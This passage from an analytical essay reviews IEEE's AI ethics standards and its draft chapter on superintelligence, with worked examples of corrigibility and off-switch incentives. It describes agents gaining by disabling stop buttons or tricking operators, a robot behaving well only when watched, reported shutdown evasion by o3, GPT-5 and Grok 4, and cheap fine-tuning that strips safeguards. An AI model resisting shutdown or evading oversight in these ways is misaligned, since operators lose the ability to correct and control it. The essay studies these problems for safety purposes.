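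Each entry in the draft has three parts: an issue, some background and a candidate recommendation. One issue is that poor documentation hinders ethical design. According to the background, it is often unclear what data a system processes, or how. The recommendation is to require software engineers to document their systems' data flows, performance, limitations and risks. This format let a committee record a problem it could not solve. On how to build moral norms into a computer, for instance, the recommendation begins "Research on this front should be encouraged".

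The first chapter sets out four general principles for all AI, from care robots to chatbots.

| Principle | Issue | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Human benefit | How to ensure that systems do not infringe human rights | Set up standards and regulators to oversee safety checks and accident investigations |
| Responsibility | How to make systems accountable | Clarify who is liable, and register each system's key features |
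| Transparency | How to make systems transparent | Write standards with measurable, testable levels of transparency |
| Education and awareness | How to limit misuse | Teach the public and the police about the risks |

The register under the second principle was to include a system's intended use, its training data and the goal or reward that it optimises. Listing the goal or reward could have helped inspectors find specification errors. For example, an inspector who read that a vacuum cleaner earns points for collecting dirt might guess that it could earn more by tipping the dirt out and collecting it again. This information would help less with a system that learns, because two systems trained on the same reward can behave differently.

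### Teaching a system a community's norms

The second committee worked on value alignment for systems with a specific job. It saw no way to represent a value such as respect directly in a program. A norm is easier to represent because it is an instruction to act in a certain way in a certain context, such as "knock before entering a patient's room". The committee reasoned that a system that followed a community's whole network of norms would also reflect the community's values, even if no part of the program corresponded to a value. It divided the work into three steps.

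1. **Identify the norms.** Laws are written down, but most social norms appear only in people's behaviour, language and customs, so researchers have to go and study them. Norms vary between communities and between tasks, and a driverless car needs different ones from a hospital robot. The committee considered a universal list unrealistic.
2. **Build them in.** Designers can work from the top down, by giving the system rules against which it checks each possible action. They can also work from the bottom up, by letting it learn from experience, roughly as a child learns what is acceptable.
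3. **Evaluate the result.** Designers should test how people and the system get on before release and throughout its use, including with tests meant to trip it up.

Norms often conflict, which the committee called "moral overload". It pointed readers to a poll about whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, in which the answer depended on who owned the robot. In such conflicts, the committee recommended giving priority to the values shared by the larger groups of people affected, and writing down the reasons. As an example, it said a driverless car should follow the priorities of its target users even if the manufacturer disagrees. The example is doubtful because the people a car is most likely to kill include pedestrians, who are not its users. The committee also suggested considering the common good and paying special attention to vulnerable people, but it gave no rule for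 weighing these against the wishes of a majority.

In the third step, the committee makes its most original point, that a machine's norms should be compatible with human norms but need not be the same. For instance, people may expect a machine to destroy itself to save a human, though they do not expect this of each other. This expectation is the reverse of Omohundro's prediction that a capable system will try to stay switched on. The committee also wanted outsiders to be able to check a system's norms, and regulators to set a minimum that the system must meet before release, but it admitted that there was no agreed method for such a check.

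This method addresses the problem of getting objectives right more fully than the company promises or the British rules do. But it still depends on someone identifying the right norm in advance, and the committee expected that systems would increasingly meet situations their designers had not foreseen. Testing would not solve this either, because the warehouse robot would pass any test it could recognise as a test.

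Developers of language models now do something similar on a much larger scale. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow its Model Spec, which it writes for users all over the world. The IEEE committee, by contrast, wanted designers to start from the norms of a particular community.

### Black boxes and an outside reviewer

A third committee dealt with how engineers and companies should work. It wanted ethics to become a core subject in engineering degrees, and it wanted companies to appoint a "chief values officer" and let employees raise ethical concerns in their daily work, not only as whistleblowers. It also gave more technical advice on "black-box" components, which are software whose workings the people using it do not fully understand, and identified deep learning as a growing source of them.

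Ethically Aligned Design predicted that, for the foreseeable future, developers would not be able to guarantee that an AI system would always work as intended. It still held the people who design, build, test and use a system responsible for the harm it does. It therefore advised engineers to use black-box components "only with extraordinary caution and ethical care", and to look for indirect ways to validate results when they could not follow the computation. It also advised them to record what the system did, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, so that people could trace a dangerous action afterwards.

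The industry did not follow the draft's advice on caution, and nearly all the leading systems now depend on deep learning. The draft itself quotes the computer scientist Michael Kearns as suggesting that people would have to accept less effective algorithms to get transparent ones. A bank might accept that for loan decisions if a regulator insisted, but a company trying to outpace its rivals had no reason to. The advice on recording and indirect checks has proved more practical, because engineers can follow it without giving up deep learning.

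The committee also proposed an independent, internationally coordinated body to check whether products meet ethical criteria. It gave the example of Jibo, a companion robot whose makers promised that it could watch over children, though no organisation could issue a seal of approval for such a device or set limits on it. The proposal drew on a paper by Andrew Tutt, who had argued for a regulator of algorithms modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves medicines. The committee's proposed body would help develop standards for performance, design and liability, and would keep products off the market until they were deemed safe.

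This was a stronger proposal than anything the companies had offered, because it would have let an outside body keep a product off the market. The committee also wanted the body to consider how products change after release and interact with other products, which a single test before release would miss. But the committee did not explain which governments would grant this power or who would fund the body. The IEEE is an association of engineers and cannot create a regulator, and no international body with this role exists.

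### The editions of 2017 and 2019

The first draft was arguably too broad, covering topics from university courses to weapons. It was also largely Western. The contributors admitted that most of them came from North America and Europe, and one chapter warned against considering only ethical foundations influenced by the West.

Version 2, published in December 2017, addressed the second criticism more than the first. It had 13 chapters, up from eight, with new ones on well-being, systems that respond to emotions, virtual and mixed reality, policy, and classical ethics. The last of these drew on Buddhism, Shinto and Ubuntu, a southern African tradition in which people become persons through their relations with others. It added ideas missing from the first draft, but adding a separate chapter did not change the assumptions behind the other 12.

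The first edition, published in March 2019, was the final text. It no longer had separate chapters on weapons or mixed reality, and a chapter on sustainable development replaced the one on economics and humanitarian issues. The four general principles had become eight: human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. Effectiveness means that makers and operators should provide evidence that a system is fit for its purpose, and competence means that makers should specify what skills its operators need. These two principles were useful additions, and both are easier to check than respect for human rights.

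The principle of transparency became shorter and stricter. In 2016 it began with a question about how to make systems transparent. By 2019, as IEEE quotes it, the principle was that the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable". An engineer still could not tell from this how much to disclose, or to whom. A standard had to specify those details, and the main response to criticism that Ethically Aligned Design was too broad was to write standards that each covered one subject.

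### From transparency to IEEE 7001

IEEE approved the transparency project on 7 December 2016, six days before the draft came out (IEEE, 2022). A standard's number begins with P while it is in development, so this one was P7001 until the board approved it in December 2021. IEEE published it on 4 March 2022.

Winfield's working group had to define transparency in a way that could be tested. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI guidelines included transparency, and complain that each set had its own vague definition. Unlike energy consumption, transparency is also not a physical quantity that an instrument can measure. The group therefore described features that a system either has or lacks, and arranged them in levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

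Different people need different information, so the group wrote separate levels for end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. These five categories are almost unchanged from the 2016 draft, which explained why each needed transparency. The levels for two of them are given below from the 2021 draft of the standard, in a shortened version for robots.

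| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visual guide or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, users' commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log in a standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
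| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but the levels for users are not cumulative, so a robot could have the "why" function without the visual guide. The group set the higher levels beyond what most robots could do, to push designers to improve them.

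### Grading the warehouse robot

The warehouse-cleaning robot, which cuts across a walkway when its supervisor is away, is a good test of these levels. Suppose its maker has provided the following.

| Group | What the maker provides | Level |
|---|---|---|
| End users | A manual and a "why" button | 1 and 3 |
| Public and bystanders | The robot announces that it is a robot | 1 |
| Safety certifiers | A description of the system and how the maker validated it | 2 |
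| Accident investigators | A camera recording and a time-stamped log | 2 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management and an ethical risk assessment | 2 |

The robot complies with the draft, and would comply even if it came with only the manual, because level 1 for a single group is enough. Winfield and colleagues recognise that claiming compliance alone would be misleading, and want makers to state the level for each group. Each level should depend on the harm the robot could do, which the maker should determine through an ethical risk assessment such as the one in BS 8611.

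The "why" button would not help the supervisor much, because she can press it only when she is there, and the robot then takes the safe route and can give a good reason for it. The log would be more useful, because anyone who compared it with the staff rota would see that the robot crosses the walkway only when she is away. But the log is meant for investigators, who would normally open it after an accident. Her company could check it every week, but reaching the same level does not require this.

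A function that let the robot answer "What would you do if I left the floor?" might expose the short cut directly. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues described such functions as beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now answer the question fluently, but the answer helps only if it matches what the robot would do. The group anticipated part of this difficulty by defining transparency as the transfer of "honest" information, meaning neither false nor deceptive. But to check that the robot's answer is honest, a tester would still have to observe the robot without being detected.

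Another problem with logging the robot's reasons, at level 4 for investigators, is that a robot that has learned by trial and error may not store reasons in a readable form. Winfield and colleagues ask whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it without understanding how the whole behaves. They also cite research in which explanations made people too confident in a model. They argue that grading such systems is still worthwhile because a low grade shows their lack of transparency.

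The IEEE 7001 working group did not consider AGI and expected to update the standard if necessary. The standard still went further than BS 8611 by setting requirements that a product can meet or fail.

### From values to requirements in IEEE 7000

IEEE 7001 covers one property of a finished system, while IEEE 7000 is a procedure for deciding which properties a system should have. Both are explicit ethical standards in Winfield's sense. IEEE approved the project for 7000 in June 2016, before the draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* existed, and published the standard on 15 September 2021 (IEEE, 2021). The international bodies ISO and IEC adopted it the next year as *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022).

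*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) illustrates the procedure with an app that would track older customers inside a fashion shop. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. The standard has five processes, which would work roughly like this for the app.

1. **Explore the context.** The team describes what the app is for, where people will use it and whom it will affect.
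2. **Find and rank the values.** The team and representatives of those affected consider what good and harm the app would do if many people used it. They also consider what it would do to people's characters over time, and which of their own principles it might threaten. They group the answers under core values such as helpfulness and privacy, and the organisation's leaders rank these.
3. **Write ethical requirements.** The team turns each value into something it can build or do. Privacy might require that customers can consent easily, after reading an explanation that a layperson understands.
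4. **Design around the risks.** The team looks for ways in which the app could harm these values, and chooses features that avoid or reduce the harm.
5. **Keep the choices open to view.** The team tells the people affected what it decided, and records its decisions so that an auditor could follow them.

Requirements can be non-technical. The value of helpfulness also requires the shop to hire enough staff, because a big green help button is useless if no one comes.

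The second process can produce many values. In three case studies, participants named an average of 16 to 19 each. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 63 values the service could promote and 54 ways it could violate them. The organisation then has to rank the values. The criteria include whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking and whether the ranking takes existing ethical guidelines into account.

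Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting from a ready-made list of principles. One group of students read such a list before analysing the shop's app, and named privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group visited the shop without reading the list and talked to older customers, who cared most about getting help and would share their location in exchange. Because the groups differed in both what they read and whom they met, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the list from that of the visit, but it does suggest that designers should talk to users. Customers' views alone cannot settle how the ethical issues are ranked, because the law protects privacy even if shoppers would trade it away.

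The procedure is also relevant to the complaint about Western bias. Spiekermann and Winkler report that in 2017 an American Alexa device answered "I am so sad" with "I wish I had arms to cuddle you", while its Russian counterpart from Yandex replied, "No one said life is a fun event". Neither answer is simply wrong, and a team following IEEE 7000 would have to consider the culture in which people will use the assistant. Yet the three standard questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and Kant's ethics of duty, all central to Western philosophy. The standard encourages a fourth question from the local tradition where there is one. This gives other traditions more practical influence than the chapter on classical ethics did, but only as an addition to a Western core.

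IEEE 7000 states that following the standard cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral abilities and choices of the people who use it. It also warns that the standard is less usable for generic products whose context of use nobody can specify. For example, it suits a chatbot for medical advice or language teaching better than a camera system or a chip with many possible uses. The most capable AI systems today are general-purpose models that people use for almost anything, so the standard fits a company that builds a medical chatbot on such a model better than the company that trained the model. The standard has a two-page annex on control over AI systems, but it contains no requirements.

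### Failing safely

IEEE approved a project on fail-safe design, P7009, in June 2017. A fail-safe mechanism brings a machine to a safe state when something goes wrong. For example, a lift's brakes grip the rails if the cable breaks. Fail-safe design is harder for a robot that moves among people, because the safe state depends on where the robot is. A driverless car that loses its cameras should probably stop, but stopping on a level crossing could leave it in the path of a train.

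IEEE's plan for its *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* included procedures to measure and certify a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. The scale would have graded safe failure much as the levels in 7001 grade transparency. The record of the finished standard (IEEE, 2024) describes methods and tools for designing fail-safe mechanisms but does not mention the scale. IEEE published the standard on 5 July 2024 and approved a follow-on project, P7009.1, that November.

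Fail-safe design comes closer to the control problem than anything else in the series, but it mainly protects people from faults. A good fail-safe mechanism would stop the warehouse robot if its camera broke. It would not stop the robot from taking the short cut across the walkway unless an engineer had defined that as a failure, because every component would be working and the robot would be doing what its training rewarded.

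### What IEEE had published by 2026

IEEE eventually published standards from all three projects announced in the 2016 draft (7000, 7001 and 7002) and from several later projects.

| Standard | Subject | Published |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7010 | Effects of AI on human well-being | 2020 |
| IEEE 7000 | Ethical concerns during system design | 15 September 2021 |
| IEEE 7005 | Employers' use of staff data | 2021 |
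| IEEE 7007 | A shared vocabulary for ethics in robotics | 2021 |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | 4 March 2022 |
| IEEE 7002 | Data privacy process | 2022 |
| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design | 5 July 2024 |
| IEEE 7014 | Systems that imitate empathy | 2024 |
| IEEE 7003 | Algorithmic bias | 24 January 2025 |

The AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue, includes the standard on staff data, and IEEE's *PARs Under Development* lists the standard on empathy as published. Other early projects, including those on personal AI agents (P7006) and facial analysis (P7013), appear not to have led to a standard. The standard on bias took seven years. IEEE (2025) dates that project's approval to September 2023, long after the work began, which suggests that the original authorisation had lapsed and the group needed a new one.

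AI changes a great deal in five to seven years. The working groups for 7000 and 7001 finished before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they wrote with robots and specialised software in mind. Their methods also apply to chatbots, which both groups mention, but the groups could not draw on experience with systems that hundreds of millions of people use for unrelated purposes.

There is little evidence that companies use the standards. The published case studies of the method in IEEE 7000 come largely from Spiekermann's own university. Winfield and colleagues demonstrated 7001 on two fictional products, the teddy bear from the earlier risk assessment and a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. Cost should not be the obstacle, since IEEE offers 7000, 7001 and 7003 free of charge.

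IEEE has more results to report from its certification scheme, CertifAIEd, in which authorised assessors examine a product for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. IEEE counted 167 assessors in 28 countries in November 2024. By mid-2026 IEEE's list had about 300 names, many of them in Malaysia, Dubai and South Korea, so the people applying the initiative's ideas were less Western than those who first wrote them. These counts do not show how many products have passed. IEEE names the City of Vienna as one customer that had its AI programme certified. The scheme has its own criteria, so a certificate does not prove that the maker followed any of the 7000 standards.

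The initiative may have had more influence on principles written by other organizations. IEEE stated in July 2025 that *Ethically Aligned Design* had informed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and parts of the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. IEEE's claim is hard to test because so many bodies were publishing similar principles at the time.

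## IEEE's chapter on general and superintelligent AI

The chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* that dealt most directly with long-run control appeared in both drafts, but IEEE left it out of the final edition. It fills pages 49 to 55 of the 2016 text. Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah chaired the committee that wrote it. Bourgon helped run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Soares and Fallenstein worked on corrigibility, and Mallah worked for the Future of Life Institute. Much of the research the committee cited came from MIRI or from Bostrom's group at Oxford, so the chapter brought the views of a small research community to a very large association of engineers.

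### Four issues

IEEE's committee thought that highly capable AI might change the world as much as farming or the industrial revolution had, and might make it far richer. It warned that a good outcome was not guaranteed, because a small defect or mistaken assumption can do great harm once a system is capable enough.

| Issue | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable | Put much more effort into safety research as capabilities grow |
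| Safety may be difficult to add later | Choose development methods that produce systems people can easily align |
| Researchers will face harder ethical and technical questions | Set up review boards |
| AI may transform the economy and world politics | Share safety research, protect staff who raise concerns, and develop superintelligence only for everyone's benefit |

The committee measured capability by the complexity of the objectives a system can optimise, how independently it works and how many kinds of setting it works in. This was sensible because nobody had to decide when a system became "general" before taking precautions.

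The committee relied heavily on a 2016 paper by Amodei and five colleagues for its account of what could go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses an imagined cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. It might throw away a phone along with sweet wrappers, because its owner cannot check every decision and it has to learn the difference from a few answers. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting with new ways to clean. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

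Amodei and colleagues thought that researchers could discuss such accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. IEEE's committee listed their examples alongside the instrumental subgoals that Bostrom and Omohundro described, and argued that all these problems would probably be more severe in more capable systems. This is plausible for reward hacking, since a robot that hides a mess and a superintelligence that seizes control of its own reward have the same fault in their objective. The argument is weaker for self-preservation, because a cleaning robot may not model its own off switch, and engineers could fix all five of its problems without learning much about a system that does.

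The committee also wanted researchers to adopt what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls a security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could make a thing fail. Schneier's example is a company that sells toy ant farms and posts the ants separately. He noticed that the company would send live ants to any address a customer gave it, whereas most people are surprised that ants can be posted at all.

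### Five goals for every research team

The committee asked all AI research teams, including those with no plans to build AGI, to pursue five goals:

1. Contribute to research on concrete safety problems.
2. Make systems transparent, so that their operators can understand their reasoning.
3. Build secure environments for developing and testing systems that may be unsafe.
4. Ensure that systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, situations unlike their training or a sudden gain in their own abilities.
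5. Make systems corrigible.

The chapter set a demanding goal for transparency. A team should understand how and why its system works well enough to be sure that the system will avoid the failures above, even after a rapid gain in capability or a move from a small test environment to the wider world. The levels in IEEE 7001 record how much information a maker provides, whereas this goal requires the information to be sufficient for that assurance, which nobody could establish for a large neural network in 2016.

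The fourth goal presents a sudden gain in AI ability as one more condition that engineers should plan for, as they plan for bad weather when designing a bridge. This approach was unusual at the time. The committee had no data to offer comparable to the wind-speed records that bridge designers use.

### Corrigibility, and an illustration with invented numbers

IEEE defines a corrigible system as one that operators can shut down and modify, and that helps them do so or at least does not resist. Soares and colleagues had also wanted such a system not to manipulate or deceive its programmers, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to ensure that any new system it creates is correctable too.

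Suppose an agent has the same reason as the chess robot to tamper with its stop button. It gets 10 units of whatever it values if it runs and 0 if its operators press the button, which they will do with probability 0.3. It loses 1 unit by disabling the button, so it expects 10 − 1 = 9 units if it does so and 0.7 × 10 = 7 if it leaves the button alone.

Soares and colleagues examined a remedy in which an agent that is stopped receives as much utility as it would have expected from running. In this case, that amount is 10.

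| Payment when stopped | Leaves the button alone | Disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |

The compensation removes the agent's incentive to disable the button, but only if the designers set the right amount. Suppose the agent could also trick its operators into pressing the button, and would again lose 1 by doing so. Any compensation from about 6.7 to 11.4 then works. With less, the agent disables the button, and with more, it tricks the operators. A more capable agent would probably lose less by either kind of tampering. If it lost only 0.1, the range would shrink to between about 9.7 and 10.1, and if it lost nothing, only a compensation of exactly 10 would work. The designers would need to know almost exactly what the agent expected to gain by running, which is hardest to know for the agents that most need a button.

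Even with the right payment, the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the button develops a fault, and repairing it would take 0.5 off the agent's total. The agent gets 10 whether or not the button works, so a repair would leave it with 9.5. It also has no reason to build a button into a program that it writes to help with its task. Such an agent meets the weaker half of IEEE's definition, because it does not resist its operators, but it does not assist them. Soares and colleagues had no proposal that met all their conditions, so the committee was asking every research team for something that even its inventors did not know how to build.

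### What other researchers added

The committee also cited *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), a study of agents that learn from experience. In its example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and takes it inside. The robot may learn that going out brings little reward, and stay indoors even when it is dry. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if such interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do.

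They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property under certain conditions. Q-learning rates each action by the best action that could follow it. Sarsa, a related method, needs a small change because it rates each action by what the agent actually did next, which may have been the result of an interruption.

If the warehouse robot that takes a short cut only when its supervisor is away were safely interruptible, it would learn as if she never used the switch. It would take the short cut in front of her too, and she would stop it on the first day. The robot would be no safer, but what she saw would be representative of how it behaved. Like the agent that receives 10 units, it would have no reason to disable the switch or protect it.

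Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley tried to design a robot that would benefit from having an off switch. The committee cited their *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which a person and a robot are both rewarded for satisfying the person's wishes, but only the person knows what those wishes are. *The Off-Switch Game*, which they released a few weeks before the IEEE draft, applied this idea to shutdown.

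Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 0.7 probability that its owner wants this, in which case the action is worth 10. Otherwise the pile contains something important and the action is worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot shows the owner what it is about to do and lets her switch it off, she will stop it whenever the papers matter, so the expected value is 7. The robot does best by leaving the switch working, because only the owner knows whether the papers matter.

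This incentive depends on the robot being uncertain. Suppose it has watched its owner for a year and now puts the chance of a mistake at 0.01. Going ahead is then worth 9.7, and waiting is worth 9.9 if she never chooses wrongly. If she chooses wrongly one time in twenty, waiting is worth only about 9.4, and the robot does better by ignoring her. That is acceptable if its confidence is justified, but if that confidence comes from a specification error, the robot will ignore her exactly when she needs to stop it.

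Later theorists have found further limits. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues (2024) let the robot and the person see different things. They found that a robot that shares the person's goals may still do best to avoid shutdown, even if the person is fully rational, because it has information she lacks. Elliott Thornley (2024) proved in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting a few innocuous-looking conditions will often try to control whether a shutdown button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, and he and his colleagues have tried this with small agents in simple simulated worlds.

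There is still no agreed solution in 2026. Tests with o3 and GPT-5 showed that telling a language model to allow itself to be shut down often works, but those results are only about particular models.

### Safe by design

The committee advised teams to make potentially dangerous systems "safe by design", meaning that if everything goes to plan, the system should be safe without added precautions. It did not count a system as safe by design if the system had strong incentives to manipulate its operators and was prevented only by limits on its actions, however well those limits worked. The committee still wanted teams to use containment, monitors, tripwires and limits on a system's actions, but as fail-safes "rather than as a first line of defense".

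By this test, monitoring the warehouse robot by camera all day would not make it safe by design, because the robot would still gain from taking the shortcut whenever the camera failed. A robot that gave enough weight to people's safety would pass the test, and the camera would then be a backup.

It is hard to tell whether a system would behave well without its restrictions. A team could remove them to find out, but this risks the behavior the restrictions are there to prevent. The other way is to understand the system's reasoning, so the advice depends on the goal of transparency. Even so, a design team can usefully ask whether its safety plan consists only of restrictions. If it does, the team is relying on the system never finding a way around them.

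### Does the lesson of the C language apply to trained models?

The committee used an old mistake in the programming language C to show why teams should think about safety early. C stores text as a run of characters with a zero at the end and keeps no record of its length. A program that copies the text keeps going until it reaches the zero. If a programmer reserves eight bytes of memory for a first name and a user types "Elizabeth", the nine letters and the zero take up ten bytes, so the last two overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully may be able to take over the program.

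The designers of C could have stored the length in front of the text. They chose to mark the end with a zero instead because it saved memory and made the code more elegant. IEEE's committee thought they might have avoided the problem if they had also considered security. This account is slightly oversimplified, because a recorded length helps only if the program compares it with the space available. But by the time the problem became clear, a huge amount of software depended on the old format.

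The committee feared that AI developers would commit themselves to a bad method in the same way. It imagined a scale of methods with natural selection, which produced the brain by trial and error, at one end. Brains are hard to understand, and rebuilding one so that people could trust it with unchecked power "would be quite an engineering feat". At the other end is an imaginary system that is perfectly rational and understandable. The committee expected real systems to fall in between, combining human design with methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in many small steps to reduce its errors.

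The analogy fits in that the industry has built its chips, data centres and expertise around deep learning, and changing to a fundamentally different method would be enormously expensive. But the designers of C had an alternative that worked. In 2016 nobody had a method as powerful as deep learning and easier to align, so anyone following the advice would first have had to find one.

The analogy also fits badly because developers routinely change models after their initial training, with less effort than anyone has needed to retrofit C. They first train a language model on a mass of text, then train it again to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that this second stage took less than 2 percent of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. People preferred the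 answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Such changes can be fragile, however. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. There is also no dependable way to search a neural network for an unsafe goal, as a programmer can search old C code for unsafe copying. For everyday behaviour, retrofitting has proved easier than the committee feared, but it is still unknown whether it works for the aims of a system that could resist correction.

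### Review boards and what should trigger them

In its third issue, the IEEE committee warned that researchers tend to be too optimistic about their own work and may face unfamiliar moral questions, such as whether an AI system or a simulation it produces has moral weight. The committee recommended that organisations trying to build very capable systems set up review boards like those in medicine and social science. It said DeepMind and Lucid AI, a company in Texas, had already done so.

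The members should be impartial experts from a range of fields, and should work with a project from its beginning. The organisation should also decide in advance which events will lead to a special review. The committee suggested three:

- the system dramatically outperforms expectations
- it rapidly improves itself
- it fails to be corrigible

Deciding in advance is the best part of this proposal, because a team that has just had a great success is badly placed to judge whether the success is alarming. But the events need numerical thresholds. If a team predicts a score of 60 on some test, few people would want a review if its model scored 63, but most would if it scored 90. A laboratory that uses its own models to write code would also have to decide how much its work must speed up to count as rapid self-improvement. Failures of corrigibility are easier to recognise. By this standard, the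 tests in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 usually got round a shutdown would have justified a special review at OpenAI and xAI.

The committee wanted AI review boards to "support and oversee" researchers, but did not specify what a board could do after a review. In American medical research, a review board can reject a study or require changes to it. The committee also pointed out that boards protect companies from lawsuits and bad publicity. A company could satisfy the committee with a board that only gives advice, or with one whose members are secret, like DeepMind's, since the committee did not ask anyone to publish the members' names.

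Another recommendation conflicts with corrigibility. Because a team with a highly capable system would face great temptation, the committee wanted designs that lead to good results regardless of the team's moral character. But a corrigible system lets its operators change it, and bad operators could change it for the worse. Part of the conflict might be removed if the system refused harmful orders but still let its operators switch it off. However, operators who can retrain the system can remove the refusal, and a system that prevented this would no longer be corrigible. The committee asked for both properties without discussing the choice between them.

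The committee said researchers should share safety problems and good practice across companies and countries, and should be able to tell the wider research community, without fear of retribution, if their own laboratory is falling behind. It considered the case for openness about other results "not quite so clear-cut", because the technology could become so important to the economy and to world politics.

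### What the public said about it

IEEE says it received more than 200 pages of comments on the first draft. It kept the chapter in Version 2, released in December 2017, and *EADv2 Feedback* collects the responses to that version.

Emil Vlad, an engineer, made the most practical objection, apparently to the advice on safe design. He agreed with it in theory, but wrote that even makers of existing automated systems often fail to follow such advice, frequently because managers are under pressure over cost and schedule. Since customers and competitors create that pressure, he thought the best remedy was to make companies pay for the risks and accidents they cause. His objection identifies a real weakness, since the committee addressed research teams, who may not control the budget or the release date.

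In a comment on another chapter, Vlad also doubted that transparency was achievable. He argued that people use AI for problems beyond human ability, so the solutions may be beyond human understanding too. That may be true of a particular answer, but operators could still benefit from knowing what a system is trying to do, even if they cannot follow how it does it.

The Faith and Science Forum, a group in Ontario, wanted a reliable shutdown or "kill switch", and a core of control software that nobody could alter, so that neither the robot nor anyone else could delete its basic moral rules. But the operators could not then correct a rule that turned out to be wrong, which is the opposite of corrigibility. A neural network also has no separate list of moral rules to protect in this way. The forum made a stronger point in asking that a machine be able to identify who has authority over it, since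 the committee had written of "the operators" as if it were always clear who they were. In the forum's example, a household robot should obey some adults fully, children less and strangers not at all.

A contributor who signed as Nirizujafo proposed giving AGI a purpose so vague that it would have to rely on people to tell it what to do. This resembles *The Off-Switch Game*, where a robot defers to its owner because it is unsure what the owner wants. But Nirizujafo would also have let the AGI reject any request it judged unethical or contrary to its purpose, which could include a request to shut down.

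Other contributors wanted evidence and outside checks. Marc Böhlen, a professor at Buffalo, argued that AGI would at least draw on existing systems, so designers should learn from their failures. He proposed a public database that would record how each failure happened, who dealt with it and what it cost. Such records would help with specification errors, but less so with a system that behaves well until nobody can correct it. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester, listed banking, pharmaceuticals and tobacco among the industries that had failed to regulate themselves. IEEE printed his request for unbiased third-party checks, which a review board appointed by the company would not satisfy.

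### Why the first edition left it out

The first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in March 2019, omits the chapter. IEEE wrote in the acknowledgements that it could not include the work of this committee and two others, on autonomous weapons and extended reality, "for timing reasons". Once the chapters had completed review and IEEE had accepted them, it could add them to the document or publish them elsewhere.

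The explanation is plausible but thin. The committee had first published its text more than two years earlier, so the delay was probably in revision or review. AGI and autonomous weapons were also among the most disputed subjects in the drafts, though this does not show that IEEE wanted to avoid them. IEEE thanked Bourgon and Mallah by name and described their work as ongoing.

IEEE still addresses control in its executive summary, where it asks governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to AI systems and to adopt rules that ensure "effective human control" over those decisions. This passage appears under legal accountability and concerns who makes decisions and who is liable for them. The summary does not mention the possibility that a system might resist its operators.

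## The Asilomar AI Principles

The Beneficial AI conference opened at Asilomar in California on 5 January 2017, about three weeks after IEEE released its first draft. Richard Mallah, who co-chaired IEEE's committee on superintelligence, helped organise the conference. The participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. Five of them deal with longer-term issues, including superintelligence, and remain in the text.

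### How the participants chose the principles

The Future of Life Institute held the conference as a sequel to its 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the programme and attendees. The winners of the 2015 grants first reported on their work at a two-day workshop, which was followed by two and a half days of talks and panels on the economy, human-level AI, superintelligence and the law. Bostrom, Russell, Musk, Hassabis, Amodei and Soares spoke, and several other researchers whose work the IEEE committee had cited also attended.

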